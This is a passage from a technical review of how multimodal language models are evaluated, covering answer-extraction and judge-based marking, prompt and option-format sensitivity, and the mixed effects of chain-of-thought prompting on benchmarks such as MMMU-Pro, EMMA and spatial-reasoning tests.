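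Judges can be too lenient. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) reports that its judge had a high rate of false positives, meaning wrong answers marked as right. Long or rambling replies are a particular risk, so the *MemLens* pipeline gives zero to any reply of more than 500 words and tells the judge to reject circular reasoning. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026) first accepts replies identical to the right answer, then sends the rest to three judges from different developers, who decide by majority. This protects against one judge's errors but not against errors that all three make.

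A tester with a reliable judge can also drop the options and mark free answers against a reference, as *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) advocates. This avoids problems with option letters, but the marking of every question then depends on the judge.

#### Constrained output

The tester can instead block every token except the valid labels, so that the model has to produce one of them. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) does this only when pattern matching finds no answer in the reply. It adds the words "So the correct choice is" and has the model choose a permitted label. The researchers considered using a language model to extract the answers, but lacked the resources to run one large enough to be reliable.

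Constrained output always produces a letter to mark, even when the model would otherwise refuse the question or report that the image is missing. That letter is sometimes correct by chance. If the constraint applies from the first token, the method amounts to reading the letter probabilities and has the same faults.

#### How a tester notices a marking error

Unreadable replies are the first thing to count, separately for each model and setting. Suppose 1% of direct replies and 6% of CoT replies are unreadable, and 70% of the unreadable ones contained the right answer. Marking them all wrong lowers the direct score by 0.7 points and the CoT score by 4.2, so the marking alone makes CoT prompting look 3.5 points worse relative to direct answering than it is. Some testers replace missing answers with random ones, as *ABCD* does. On four-option questions, this adds a quarter of a point on average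 for every 1% of replies without an answer.

A score far below chance is another sign, like the 12.7% that a GPT-3 model got on yes-or-no questions. So is an implausible number of As or Is among the extracted letters. The most informative check is to mark the same replies by two methods and read the cases where they disagree. The tester should do this for every setting, because a marking rule that works on single-letter replies may fail on long rationales.

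### Promptception: 61 prompts for the same questions

Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, wrote 61 types of prompt to measure how much the prompt matters for multimodal models. They tested ten models on three benchmarks: MMStar, with 1,500 questions about single images; MMMU-Pro, mainly in its four-option version; and MVBench, with questions about videos. Their baseline prompt labels the options "A.", "B." and so on, and ends with "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly." Other prompts change the layout, add spelling mistakes, promise a $100 tip, threaten penalties or ask for step-by-step reasoning.

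They report that minor changes in phrasing and structure moved accuracy by up to 15%. Prompts that changed the task had larger effects. When the prompt told Gemini 1.5 Pro to act as a careless student, the model's MMMU-Pro score fell by 40 points, which shows that it follows instructions.

Ismithdeen and colleagues summarise each model's scores with a *trimmed mean*, which drops the highest and lowest 10% and averages the rest so that a few extreme scores cannot dominate. Two of the 61 prompts are for videos only, so each model has 59 scores on MMMU-Pro. The trimmed mean drops the six highest and six lowest and averages the other 47. The table gives their results for three models on the four-option questions, in percent. The column of ranges covers the baseline and six other prompts that use the same instruction but change the option labels, the headings or the position of the instruction.

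| Model | Baseline prompt | Seven layouts, same instruction | Trimmed mean | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-38B | 59.3 | 59.3–59.9 | 57.9 | 59.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.3 | 56.6–59.5 | 57.0 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | 53.5 | 52.4–56.2 | 57.8 | 68.0 |

With the baseline prompt, the open-weight model InternVL2.5-38B leads GPT-4o by 5.8 points. On the trimmed mean it leads by 0.1, or about two questions out of 1,730. Gemini leads GPT-4o by 4.8 points with the baseline prompt but trails it by 0.8 on the trimmed mean. When each model gets its best prompt, GPT-4o is first by a clear margin.

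GPT-4o's rank changes when it is allowed to write something before the answer, but not when the layout of the question changes. It comes last of the three models in all seven layouts. GPT-4o scored 52.7% when told to respond only with the letter, and 66.2% when told only that the last line should have the form "Answer:" and a letter. InternVL's score fell from 59.5% to 57.7% with the same change, so its lead of 6.8 points over GPT-4o became a deficit of 8.5. Vals AI's CoT score for the same version of GPT-4o, 64.01%, is also much closer to 66.2% than to 52.7%.

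The baseline column compares direct answers, but the trimmed mean mixes prompts that allow reasoning with prompts that forbid it, so its value depends on how many of each kind the researchers wrote. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it also leaves out the prompts that gave the most room to reason, because the six highest scores that the trimming removes include all four CoT prompts and the last-line prompt.

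The best-prompt column isn't quite fair to InternVL. In the CoT prompts, Ismithdeen and colleagues told GPT-4o and Gemini to put the answer on the last line, but told the open models to respond only with the letter. InternVL therefore had to reason step by step without writing out the steps. Its best score came from a direct-answer prompt.

All three models are old, and their ranking no longer matters to anyone choosing a model. But the same confusion can arise with newer models whenever one prompt allows reasoning and another doesn't.

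### Flaw or Artifact: is the marking to blame?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies came from rigid marking. They tested seven language models on six text-only benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They marked the answers by conventional rules where these existed, and also had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge them.

The difference was largest on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Under the conventional rule, Gemma-2-9B scored anywhere from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The models' ranking also varied less between templates. Hua and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two templates put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.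 Averaged over all pairs of templates, it rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models.

To check the judge, three students marked 600 answers from each benchmark by hand. Their majority verdicts agreed well with the judge's overall (kappa 0.92), but less well on questions about long stories (0.67). Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge made almost no difference.

This is good evidence against the conventional rule, but on the multiple-choice benchmarks that rule scored the probabilities of the options rather than written answers. The experiment therefore changed two things at once, replacing letter probabilities with written answers and a fixed rule with a judge, so it doesn't show that pattern matching on written answers causes such swings. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the conventional rule did score written answers, using software that recognises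 equivalent formulas. The rank correlation there was 0.96 by both methods.

Some sensitivity remained after the change of marking. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the rank correlation for the four open models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. A model's average can also stay the same while many of its individual answers change. The students marked Gemma-2-9B right on all 12 templates or wrong on all 12 for just 52% of the GPQA questions they checked.

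#### Does the argument apply to Promptception?

For the large models, errors in extracting answers mostly don't explain the differences in score between prompts. Ismithdeen and colleagues had the models write their answers, searched the text for a letter, and passed unclear replies to GPT-4o mini. When they checked the results on MMStar by hand, the extracted letter matched a human reading in 99.7% of cases for InternVL2.5-38B and 99.3% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's score on that benchmark ranged from 51.0% to 62.3% across five ways of asking for the answer. Extraction errors in fewer than 1% of replies cannot account for an 11-point range unless nearly all of them fell under one or two prompts.

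The check covered only two models, and the smaller models had other problems. Many prompts used "$LETTER" as a placeholder for the answer, and InternVL2.5-1B sometimes copied it literally. With a prompt that asked it to play a politician, this lowered the model's MMMU-Pro score by 17.2 points. These replies contain no answer for a judge to extract. In METR's terms the failure is spurious, because a tester could fix it by replacing the placeholder with an example such as "Answer: B".

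The dollar sign also made GPT-4o refuse more often, so Ismithdeen and colleagues removed it from that model's prompts. They excluded GPT-4o's remaining refusals from its scores but counted other models' unreadable replies as wrong. GPT-4o's scores may therefore be slightly too high in comparison.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hua and colleagues varied the wording and the option labels, but none of their multiple-choice templates told the model to reason or forbade it. When Ismithdeen and colleagues changed only the layout, the scores of the three models in the table changed by 0.6 to 3.8 points. The large effects they found for GPT-4o came from allowing or preventing text before the answer, which Hua and colleagues did not test. A tester measuring how robust a model is to wording should allow the same amount of reasoning in every prompt. Running dozens of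 prompts takes a lot of computation, but statistical methods can estimate a model's accuracy over many prompts from fewer runs.

### Option labels and newer models

Even the punctuation of answer options can affect a model's score. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) combined four kinds of option label, four ways of punctuating them and three separators into 48 formats, and tested seven multimodal models on five benchmarks in every format. They repeated the questions with the options in different positions to rule out a preference for one position as the explanation. On A-OKVQA, a set of general-knowledge questions about photographs, LLaVA-OneVision scored almost 50 points higher in one format than in another, and rose from second-last to first.

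Part of the cause is the *tokenizer*, the software that splits text into tokens. It may split "(A)" into the tokens "(A" and ")", so the model never receives a plain "A", the token it is supposed to answer with. On average, formats with this problem lowered LLaVA-1.5's score by about 43 points but did not lower Phi-4's. Scores varied least for Gemma-3, whose tokenizer always kept the letter separate. This matters for MMMU-Pro, which uses the "(A)" format.

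However, the largest effects seem confined to particular combinations of model and benchmark. When Rosenthal and colleagues replaced each benchmark's usual format with one that had worked well for the model elsewhere, the average score on A-OKVQA rose by about 22 points, but the averages on the other benchmarks changed by at most one point. Ismithdeen and colleagues found that switching from "A." to "(A)" on MMMU-Pro changed LLaVA-OneVision's score by 0.1 points and Qwen2-VL's by 1.0.

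Rosenthal and colleagues also tested some larger and newer models on V*Bench, which asks about small details in high-resolution images:

| Model | Lowest of 48 formats | Highest of 48 formats |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.7% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.2-nano | 57.2% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.2-mini | 67.6% | 71.8% |

The two GPT-5.2 models' scores each vary by about 4 points across formats. Their order never changes, because the mini version scores about 10 points higher on average and is ahead in every format. The two Qwen models are only 3 points apart on average, and the smaller one scores higher in 7 of the 48 formats. A 4-point variation would also be enough to reorder the top of Vals AI's MMMU-Pro ranking.

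Other work from 2026 suggests that the content of a prompt matters more than its phrasing. *Grounding on Request* (2026) trained a vision-language model to rely on either the image or its caption, as the user requests. Rewording the question or the request made little difference. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) began a model's reasoning with a statement that contradicted the image and varied how the statement was introduced. When the statement had no introduction, MiMo-VL-7B still read the equation 2⁸ = 4ˣ correctly from the image. When the words "Looking at the image" came first, the model used the statement's false exponent and answered 5 instead of 4. Those words change what the text claims about the image, so this differs from sensitivity to how an instruction is worded.

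A formatting cue can also lead a model to answer without relying on the image. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) found that large proprietary models such as GPT-4o benefited disproportionately from a bare answer tag in the prompt, and that accuracy fell only slightly with as much as 75% of the visual evidence covered. None of these experiments included the leading models of late 2026, so the 4-point variation of the GPT-5.2 models is the closest guide to how much option formatting might change their scores.

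## Asking for step-by-step reasoning, and where it raises scores

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting can raise a score by more than ten points, make no difference or lower it, depending on the model and the kind of question.

### Running a CoT test

The tester keeps the question, image and options from the direct-answer prompt but replaces the instruction with a CoT one, such as MMMU-Pro's, which asks for the answer on the last line. The exact wording may matter little. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested text questions and found that using different CoT instructions had negligible effects.

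The limit on reply length must be high enough for the longest rationales. A direct reply takes a few tokens, but a rationale can take several hundred. If the limit cuts off a reply before the answer on its last line, the extraction software finds no answer or mistakes a letter in the middle of the reasoning for one. Hard questions probably produce the longest rationales, so a tight limit lowers scores most on the questions where reasoning could help most. The tester should count the replies that reached the limit and, if there are more than a few, repeat the test with a higher limit.

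The tester also needs to check that the model wrote a rationale, and wrote it before the answer. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) added "Let's think step-by-step" to prompts that asked GPT-4 for a numerical rating. Sometimes GPT-4 wrote no reasoning, and sometimes it gave the rating first and the reasons afterwards. Reasons written after an answer cannot improve it. When the prompt explicitly required reasons first, GPT-4 gave them first, but its ratings still matched people's less well than without CoT prompting.

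When a model skips the reasoning it was asked to write, the effect of reasoning looks smaller than it is. Suppose reasoning adds 10 points when the model writes it, but the model does so for only a random 60% of the questions. The measured gain is then about 6 points. To find skipped reasoning, testers can use software to flag replies with very few words before the answer, then read a sample of the rest.

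### Labels that don't match the setting

The name of a setting does not always tell the reader whether the model could reason in writing:

| Label | Instruction | Can the model write a rationale? |
|---|---|---|
| "Direct" (Meincke and colleagues) | Answer without any explanation or thinking | No |
| "Chain of thought", open models (Ismithdeen and colleagues) | Think step by step, but reply only with the letter | No |
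| "Default" (Meincke and colleagues) | None | Yes, and it usually does |
| "CoT" (Yue and colleagues) | Think step by step, then put the letter on the last line | Yes |

Ismithdeen and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is ineffective for open models. Their experiment cannot support this, because their prompts did not let these models write out the steps. In their advice for proprietary models, they warn that letter-only replies can suppress reasoning and reduce accuracy.

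The "default" prompt has the opposite problem. Meincke and colleagues gave the models only the question, with no instruction or required answer format, and in most cases the models reasoned briefly before answering. If a tester used such a prompt as the "no CoT" condition, the models would be reasoning in both conditions, so the difference in scores would be small even if writing out the steps helped a great deal.

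### Why writing out the steps can help

A language model calculates each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of sequential operations per token, however hard the question is. To answer the profit-margin question directly, the model has to read eight bars, calculate four margins and compare them within that limit.

If the model writes "15/50 = 30%" first, the result becomes part of the text, and the model can use it when it compares the margins. Writing out intermediate results this way splits one long calculation into several short ones. Hu et al. (2026) note in *CoLT* that theoretical work has shown that CoT lets networks of fixed depth solve problems with many dependent steps that they could not otherwise solve.

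Asking for step-by-step reasoning works through ordinary next-word prediction. In an example from the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the request makes the reply open with "Let's break down the problem step by step", and a worked solution naturally follows those words.

If this explanation is right, CoT prompting should help most with long calculations and least with questions that mainly test knowledge. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found this pattern in three language models tested on text questions. The average gain was about 61 points on both GSM8K and MATH, but only 3.2 on MMLU and 1.4 on ARC-Challenge. One model, Qwen-7B, rose from 23.1% to 91.1% on GSM8K and stayed at 90.5% on ARC-Challenge. The researchers had considered the stronger hypothesis that reasoning would lower scores on the knowledge tests, but they saw no losses there once they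 extracted the answers correctly. On HumanEval, a programming test, Qwen-7B lost 28.7 points while the other two models gained 9.1 and 23.2, so the type of task alone does not determine whether CoT helps.

*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis by Sprague and colleagues that covered more than 100 papers and found a similar pattern. CoT prompting helped most when a task had a symbolic structure or consisted of parts that had to be combined. In several other settings, direct answers were about as accurate.

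A model may not need to write out steps to reach the higher accuracy. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) changed a model's internal state once, just before it replied to a direct prompt. Over 25 tasks, LLaMA 3.1 8B averaged 46% with the ordinary direct prompt, 69% with CoT prompting and 85% with the altered state, which used about a tenth as many tokens as CoT. However, they built the alteration for each question from states sorted by whether each led to the correct answer, so the 85% depends on the answer key and the model could not achieve it in a test.

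### MMMU-Pro with and without reasoning

The MMMU-Pro comparison uses models from 2024, but it is still useful because Yue and colleagues broke down the effect of CoT prompting by model and discipline. With ordinary text-and-image questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 12.3 points, rising from 42.7% to 55.0%, while LLaVA-OneVision-72B gained very little. VILA-1.5-40B did much worse with the CoT prompt. Yue and colleagues suggest that it had trouble following the instruction and keeping to the answer format. If so, some of its lost points may reflect replies the software could not read rather than bad reasoning.

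The table shows accuracy by discipline in the vision-only version, in percent:

| Discipline | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, CoT | LLaVA-OneVision-72B, direct | LLaVA-OneVision-72B, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 42.8 | 57.5 | 24.5 | 29.3 |
| Technology and engineering | 23.2 | 37.7 | 20.7 | 23.0 |
| Science | 38.5 | 46.7 | 22.6 | 23.9 |
| Health and medicine | 44.3 | 49.7 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| Humanities and social science | 57.9 | 60.1 | 36.6 | 32.1 |
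| Art and design | 61.6 | 63.1 | 37.5 | 20.4 |

GPT-4o gained more than 14 points in business and in engineering, but only about 2 in the humanities and in art. Business counts as a technical subject here because it includes accounting and finance, where many questions require a calculation. LLaVA-OneVision also gained in the three disciplines where GPT-4o gained most, though by much less, and it lost 17 points in art and design.

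The gap between the two models' scores therefore depends on the prompt. In technology and engineering, GPT-4o leads by less than 3 points with direct answers and by almost 15 with CoT prompting.

#### The higher-of-two rule

MMMU-Pro publishes the higher of each model's direct and CoT scores, so a model like VILA does not lose points for a prompt that it cannot handle. The same rule means that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's published score includes its full gain from reasoning. On the ten-option questions, Claude's published score is 55.0%, one point above GPT-4o's 54.0%, and Claude would not have that lead without its CoT score.

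The published vision-only scores do not seem to follow the rule. Yue and colleagues also tested 13 models with two CoT prompts, one of which told the model to write out the question from the picture before solving it. For all 13, the published vision-only score is identical to the score with that prompt, even where another prompt did better. GPT-4o mini scored 35.6% without the extra instruction, but its published score is 35.2%. LLaVA-OneVision-72B's direct score is about 1.6 points above its CoT score when disciplines are weighted by their number of subjects, yet its published score is again the one from the prompt with the extra instruction. These small differences could change the order of models with close scores. The vision-only column is best read as the result of one fixed CoT prompt.

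### EMMA: the effect depends on the model

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Can MLLMs Reason in Multimodality?*, introduced EMMA, a benchmark of 2,788 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and coding. They wanted questions that a model cannot solve from a description of the image. To filter questions from older benchmarks, they replaced each image with a written caption and had three models each answer every question ten times. They discarded any question that at least one model got right five or more times. They also added 1,796 new questions.

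They then tested seven non-reasoning models with direct and CoT prompts. All seven are from 2024. The last column applies MMMU-Pro's rule to their scores, which are in percent:

| Model | Direct answer | CoT prompting | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.08 | 37.23 | 37.23 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.61 | 29.12 | 33.61 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 33.50 | 27.08 | 33.50 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 33.46 | 27.12 | 33.46 |
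| GPT-4o | 32.42 | 32.71 | 32.71 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 27.33 | 23.82 | 27.33 |
| InternVL2-Llama3-76B | 25.07 | 23.35 | 25.07 |

GPT-4o ranks fifth with direct answers and second with chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, although its own score barely changes. It rises because three models above it lose between 4 and 7 points with CoT. Ranking each model by the higher of its two accuracy scores, rather than by its accuracy with a shared CoT prompt, puts GPT-4o back in fifth place.

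Hao and colleagues conclude that CoT prompting generally helps the closed models and harms the open ones. On the full benchmark, all four open models did lose accuracy, but Claude was the only closed model that clearly gained. GPT-4o answered only about eight more questions correctly, and Gemini's score fell by 4.5 points, almost entirely because its chemistry score dropped from 36.3% to 24.7%.

The evidence that CoT prompting helps the closed models looks stronger on EMMA-mini, a sample of 400 questions, where all three gained. Two of the seven models gained on this sample after losing on the full set: Gemini gained 2 points, and the open model InternVL2-Llama3-76B gained 2.75 after losing 1.72. The disagreement may not be due only to chance, because EMMA-mini has an equal number of questions from each subject, while chemistry makes up 42% of the full set.

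The effect also depended on the kind of question. CoT prompting generally helped the closed models count objects that met several conditions, but nearly all models did worse with it on questions about transforming shapes. Hao and colleagues suspect that words can describe where objects are but don't work well for imagining how a shape will look after it moves. They also noticed more invented details in the open models' rationales.

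### Higher average accuracy, fewer questions always right

A model can get more answers right on average and still become less dependable. Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School tested this with the 198 text-only questions of GPQA Diamond, a science test. They asked each question 25 times with each prompt and calculated average accuracy and the share of questions the model answered correctly all 25 times.

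Chain-of-thought prompting raised average accuracy for the five non-reasoning models compared with direct answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained the most, at 13.5 points, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 11.7. GPT-4o-mini gained the least, and its 4.4-point increase was not statistically significant. The share of questions answered correctly in all 25 attempts rose by 10.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and did not change significantly for GPT-4o. It fell for the other three models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, despite its gain in average accuracy, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which lost 17.2 points.

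An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a model that answers directly always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong. Its average accuracy is 50%, and it is right on every trial for 50% of the questions. With CoT prompting, it has a 90% chance of getting any question right on each trial. Its average accuracy rises to 90%, but its chance of getting a given question right on 25 trials in a row is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. Each new rationale gives the model another chance to make a mistake, even on questions it always got right with direct answers.

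A benchmark that asks each question once can estimate only average accuracy. That is enough for ranking models, but a hospital or a bank may care more about how often the model gets the same question wrong on a second attempt. But requiring 25 correct answers is very strict, because a question with 24 correct answers counts as a failure, just like a question with none.

The comparison with direct answers also overstates how useful the CoT instruction is to most users. Users do not usually forbid a model to explain its reasoning, and many of the models reasoned under the default prompt anyway. Part of the measured gain therefore comes from the direct instruction lowering scores. CoT replies took 35% to 600% longer than direct ones, or about 5 to 15 seconds more.

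### Mathematics, science and charts in 2026 studies

More recent studies repeat the comparison with newer models, though most of those models were a year or more old by late 2026. The leading models of late 2026 are reasoning models, so the gains below do not apply to them directly.

*Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, covering 14 non-reasoning multimodal models, including GPT-4.1, Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5-VL, on 12 types of task. On average, CoT prompting added 6.1 points in mathematics, 4.9 on questions about several images and 2.9 on science questions taken from the original MMMU. With several images, the models tended to describe each one in words and then reason from the descriptions. On logic puzzles and algorithmic problems, larger models often scored higher with CoT, while smaller ones tended to score lower. Scores fell on some perception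 tasks, such as counting objects.

Each of these three gains comes from a sample of only 200 questions. Averaging over 14 models reduces the noise from any one model, but all the models answered the same questions, so a different sample could shift the averages by a point or two.

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *SciVQR*. They collected 3,254 illustrated science questions from exams, textbooks and competitions, and ran some models with and without a CoT prompt. The table gives the change in points. It omits astronomy and biology because the paper swaps their figures between two of its tables.

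| Model | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Geography | All six subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | +15.1 | +9.4 | +11.2 | +2.8 | +7.9 |
| GPT-4o | +13.5 | +7.7 | +7.6 | −0.3 | +6.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | +2.3 | −1.8 | −1.5 | −5.9 | −1.1 |

Without CoT prompting, GPT-4o scored 54.6% overall and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 53.9%. With CoT prompting, Qwen2.5-VL-72B led by 1.1 points. All three models gained most from CoT prompting in mathematics and least in geography, where questions depend more on knowledge. This pattern agrees with the MMMU-Pro results by discipline and with the explanation that written steps help with long calculations.

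Guo and colleagues suggest that InternVL3-8B lost accuracy because it wrote long replies or didn't follow the required format. They don't report how many of its replies were unreadable, so it is unclear whether the model reasoned badly or the marking missed some of its answers.

*Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that CoT prompting lowered scores on ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 83.4% with direct answers and 79.2% with CoT prompting, and InternVL3.5-4B fell from 86.3% to 82.3%. Both models are small, and smaller models also gained less in the other studies. The type of question also matters. The profit-margin question requires four divisions and a comparison, but many ChartQA questions require only reading a value from the chart or doing one simple operation on two values,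 so writing out the steps has little to add.

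## Why written reasoning can lower scores on visual questions

CoT prompting lowers scores most consistently on spatial questions, such as which of two objects is closer to the camera. These questions need little calculation and mainly require the model to identify the layout of the scene correctly. Describing that layout in words gives the model an extra chance to make a mistake.

### Seventeen models on thirteen spatial benchmarks

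*Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 13 benchmarks. Seven benchmarks mostly cover positions within a single flat image, and the other six involve 3D geometry, several views or motion. The base prompt describes the model as a spatial-reasoning assistant and instructs it to select an option. The chain-of-thought prompt adds an instruction to write out its thinking before the answer. A small language model extracted the chosen letter from each reply. Its extractions agreed almost perfectly with GPT-4o's on one model's replies (kappa above 0.99).

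The base prompt does not forbid reasoning, so "without CoT" here does not mean that models had to answer directly. The table gives average accuracy over the 13 benchmarks for five of the open models and for five GPT models, four of which the researchers added to the original 17.

| Model | Without CoT | With CoT | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58.52% | 55.95% | −2.57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.68% | 59.68% | −3.00 |
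| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.11% | 64.50% | −2.61 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 66.39% | 61.91% | −4.48 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 65.35% | 62.26% | −3.09 |
| GPT-4o | 65.05% | 65.55% | +0.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 67.40% | 67.79% | +0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 69.65% | 69.00% | −0.65 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.78% | 69.86% | +0.08 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.86% | 60.63% | −1.23 |

The three Qwen models' scores fell by about the same amount, although the largest model has 24 times as many parameters as the smallest. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did worse with CoT on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. Its largest loss was 7.7 points on CV-Bench 3D, a set of questions about depth and distance.

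Part of InternVL3.5-38B's loss may come from how replies were marked. More than half of the loss comes from two benchmarks that show several images per question. On one of them, MMSI-Bench, the score fell from 30.6% to 12.7%, about half of what guessing would give. Many replies therefore probably contained no readable answer.

The average differences for the GPT models are close to zero, but larger gains and losses on individual tests can cancel out. With CoT, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and gained 3.7 on V*Bench. Kancheti and colleagues suggest that the GPT models avoid the losses because their rationales are short. GPT-5-mini's rationales averaged about 350 characters, while Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, averaged about 3,600 and often looped or reconsidered. Their explanation is only a guess, since these models differ in many other ways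 and the GPT-5 models can reason in hidden text under either prompt.

#### Models trained to reason

Eight of the 17 models are versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that their developers trained further to reason about images. Kancheti and colleagues tested each one with the CoT prompt from its training. Seven still scored lower than the base model did without CoT (62.68%). The eighth, Vision-G1, scored 63.26%.

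Two of the seven, ThinkLite and GThinker, were less than 0.2 points behind, which is effectively a tie. The comparison is also hard on the trained models, because it sets their written reasoning against the base model's best setting. When the base model also used CoT, it scored 59.68%, and six of the eight beat that. The extra training therefore usually improved the written reasoning, but not by enough to beat the base model without CoT.

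#### GThinker's format failure

When the researchers switched these eight models to the base prompt, six improved by 0.1 to 1.8 points. Vision-G1 lost 0.4 points, and GThinker lost 23.14, falling from 62.52% to 39.38%.

Without its usual prompt, GThinker often produced malformed output. One reply consists of a marker for calling a tool, followed by blank lines until the model reached its token limit. Such a reply contains no answer letter, so it counts as wrong. The 23-point fall comes from GThinker's failure to handle an unfamiliar prompt, so it is not evidence that reasoning helped the model understand images.

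CoT appears to add about 2 points on average across all eight models, but that gain is due to a formatting problem with one of them, GThinker. Across the other seven, CoT lowers the average score by about 0.8 points.

### The blank-image test

Kancheti and colleagues tested whether models invent visual details by replacing every image with a plain grey one of the same size. With the original answer options, the base model did no better than chance, but several reasoning models scored above it. Vision-G1 reached 44.46%, compared with 38.83% for random choice. These models must have got some answers from the wording of the questions.

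The researchers then added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was the right answer to every question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76.41% of the time without CoT but only 43.4% of the time with CoT. GThinker chose it 5.55% of the time. Another reasoning model, ViGoRL, was asked where a cave was in relation to some trees. It described a cave entrance at the bottom of the grey image, gave coordinates for it, and answered that the cave was below the trees.

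ViGoRL's result is partly due to its CoT prompt, which tells it to select the most relevant option if the right answer is unclear. The base model's CoT prompt only added a request to think first, so this instruction can't explain its result.

The 33-point difference is strong evidence that asking for reasoning made the base model more likely to answer without visual evidence. It does not show that invented details caused the 3-point loss on real images. Showing that would require comparing the models' responses with the contents of the images.

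### Ruling out length, format and loss of the image

*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) makes this comparison with 15 open models and six closed ones. It is separate from the study on harnesses by Zhang and colleagues. All the questions have two options. For the open models, the software adds "Answer: (" and takes the option letter to which the model assigns the higher probability. It does this straight after the question in the direct setting, and after a rationale of up to 512 tokens in the CoT setting. Every question therefore gets a valid letter in both settings, so a failure like GThinker's cannot affect the result.

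On the main set of 2,850 questions, CoT significantly lowered the accuracy of six out of eight open models, by 1.4 to 9.2 points. It raised one model's accuracy by 2.5 points. Before blaming what the models wrote, Zhang tested three other explanations:

- *Length.* Any long text before the answer might disturb the model. Zhang replaced each rationale with equally long filler about the history of papermaking.
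- *Turn format.* A chat model divides a conversation into turns, one for each message. The answer might change because it comes in the middle of the model's own message. Zhang therefore also ended the message after the filler or rationale and asked for the answer in a new one.
- *Loss of the image.* The model might pay less attention to the image after so much text. Zhang showed the image again after the rationale.

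The table gives the results for six of the models, in percent:

| Model | Direct answer | CoT | Filler, then a new turn | CoT, then the image again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 80.3 | 71.5 | 79.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.9 | 82.1 | 86.6 | 82.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 89.6 | 84.5 | 88.7 | 84.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 76.4 | 67.2 | 74.1 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1 | 87.6 | 91.6 | 87.6 |
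| InternVL3.5-8B | 83.3 | 85.8 | 84.0 | 85.9 |

With filler text in place of a rationale, every model scored within 2.3 points of its direct score when the answer came in a new turn. When the filler and the answer were in the same turn, one model's score fell 9.3 points because the filler changed its bias between the two letters. But starting a new turn after a real rationale hardly helped, and neither did showing the image again. The content of the rationale is therefore the likely cause of the lower scores.

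Some of the questions make the loss look larger than it is. In 500 drawings of overlapping shapes, the shape in front is always the larger one, so a model can do well by choosing the larger shape. CoT interferes with that shortcut. Without these drawings, only three of the eight models score significantly lower with CoT, and one scores higher.

The main set also includes the 1,200 CV-Bench 3D questions that Kancheti and colleagues used. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores without CoT are fairly close in the two studies, at 82.0% and 83.8%, but CoT lowered its score by 2.4 points in one and 7.7 in the other. The size of the loss evidently depends on the CoT prompt and how the answer is read. InternVL3-8B scores about 85% without CoT in Zhang's test, but only 57% in the study by Kancheti and colleagues. Their setup for that model was probably faulty, so the 0.6-point CoT loss they measured for it is weak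 evidence.

### How a right answer becomes a wrong one

Zhang next examined 3,014 cases from seven models in which the direct answer was right and the CoT answer was wrong. All the cases involved drawings of overlapping shapes. Two judge models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, identified the last spatial relation stated before the conclusion of each rationale. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

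| Last relation in the rationale | Share of the losses |
|---|---|
| A false relation | 57% |
| A true relation, followed by the wrong option | 24% |
| No explicit relation | 20% |

On the same drawings, CoT also corrected 2,502 answers that had been wrong in the direct setting.

#### A false relation

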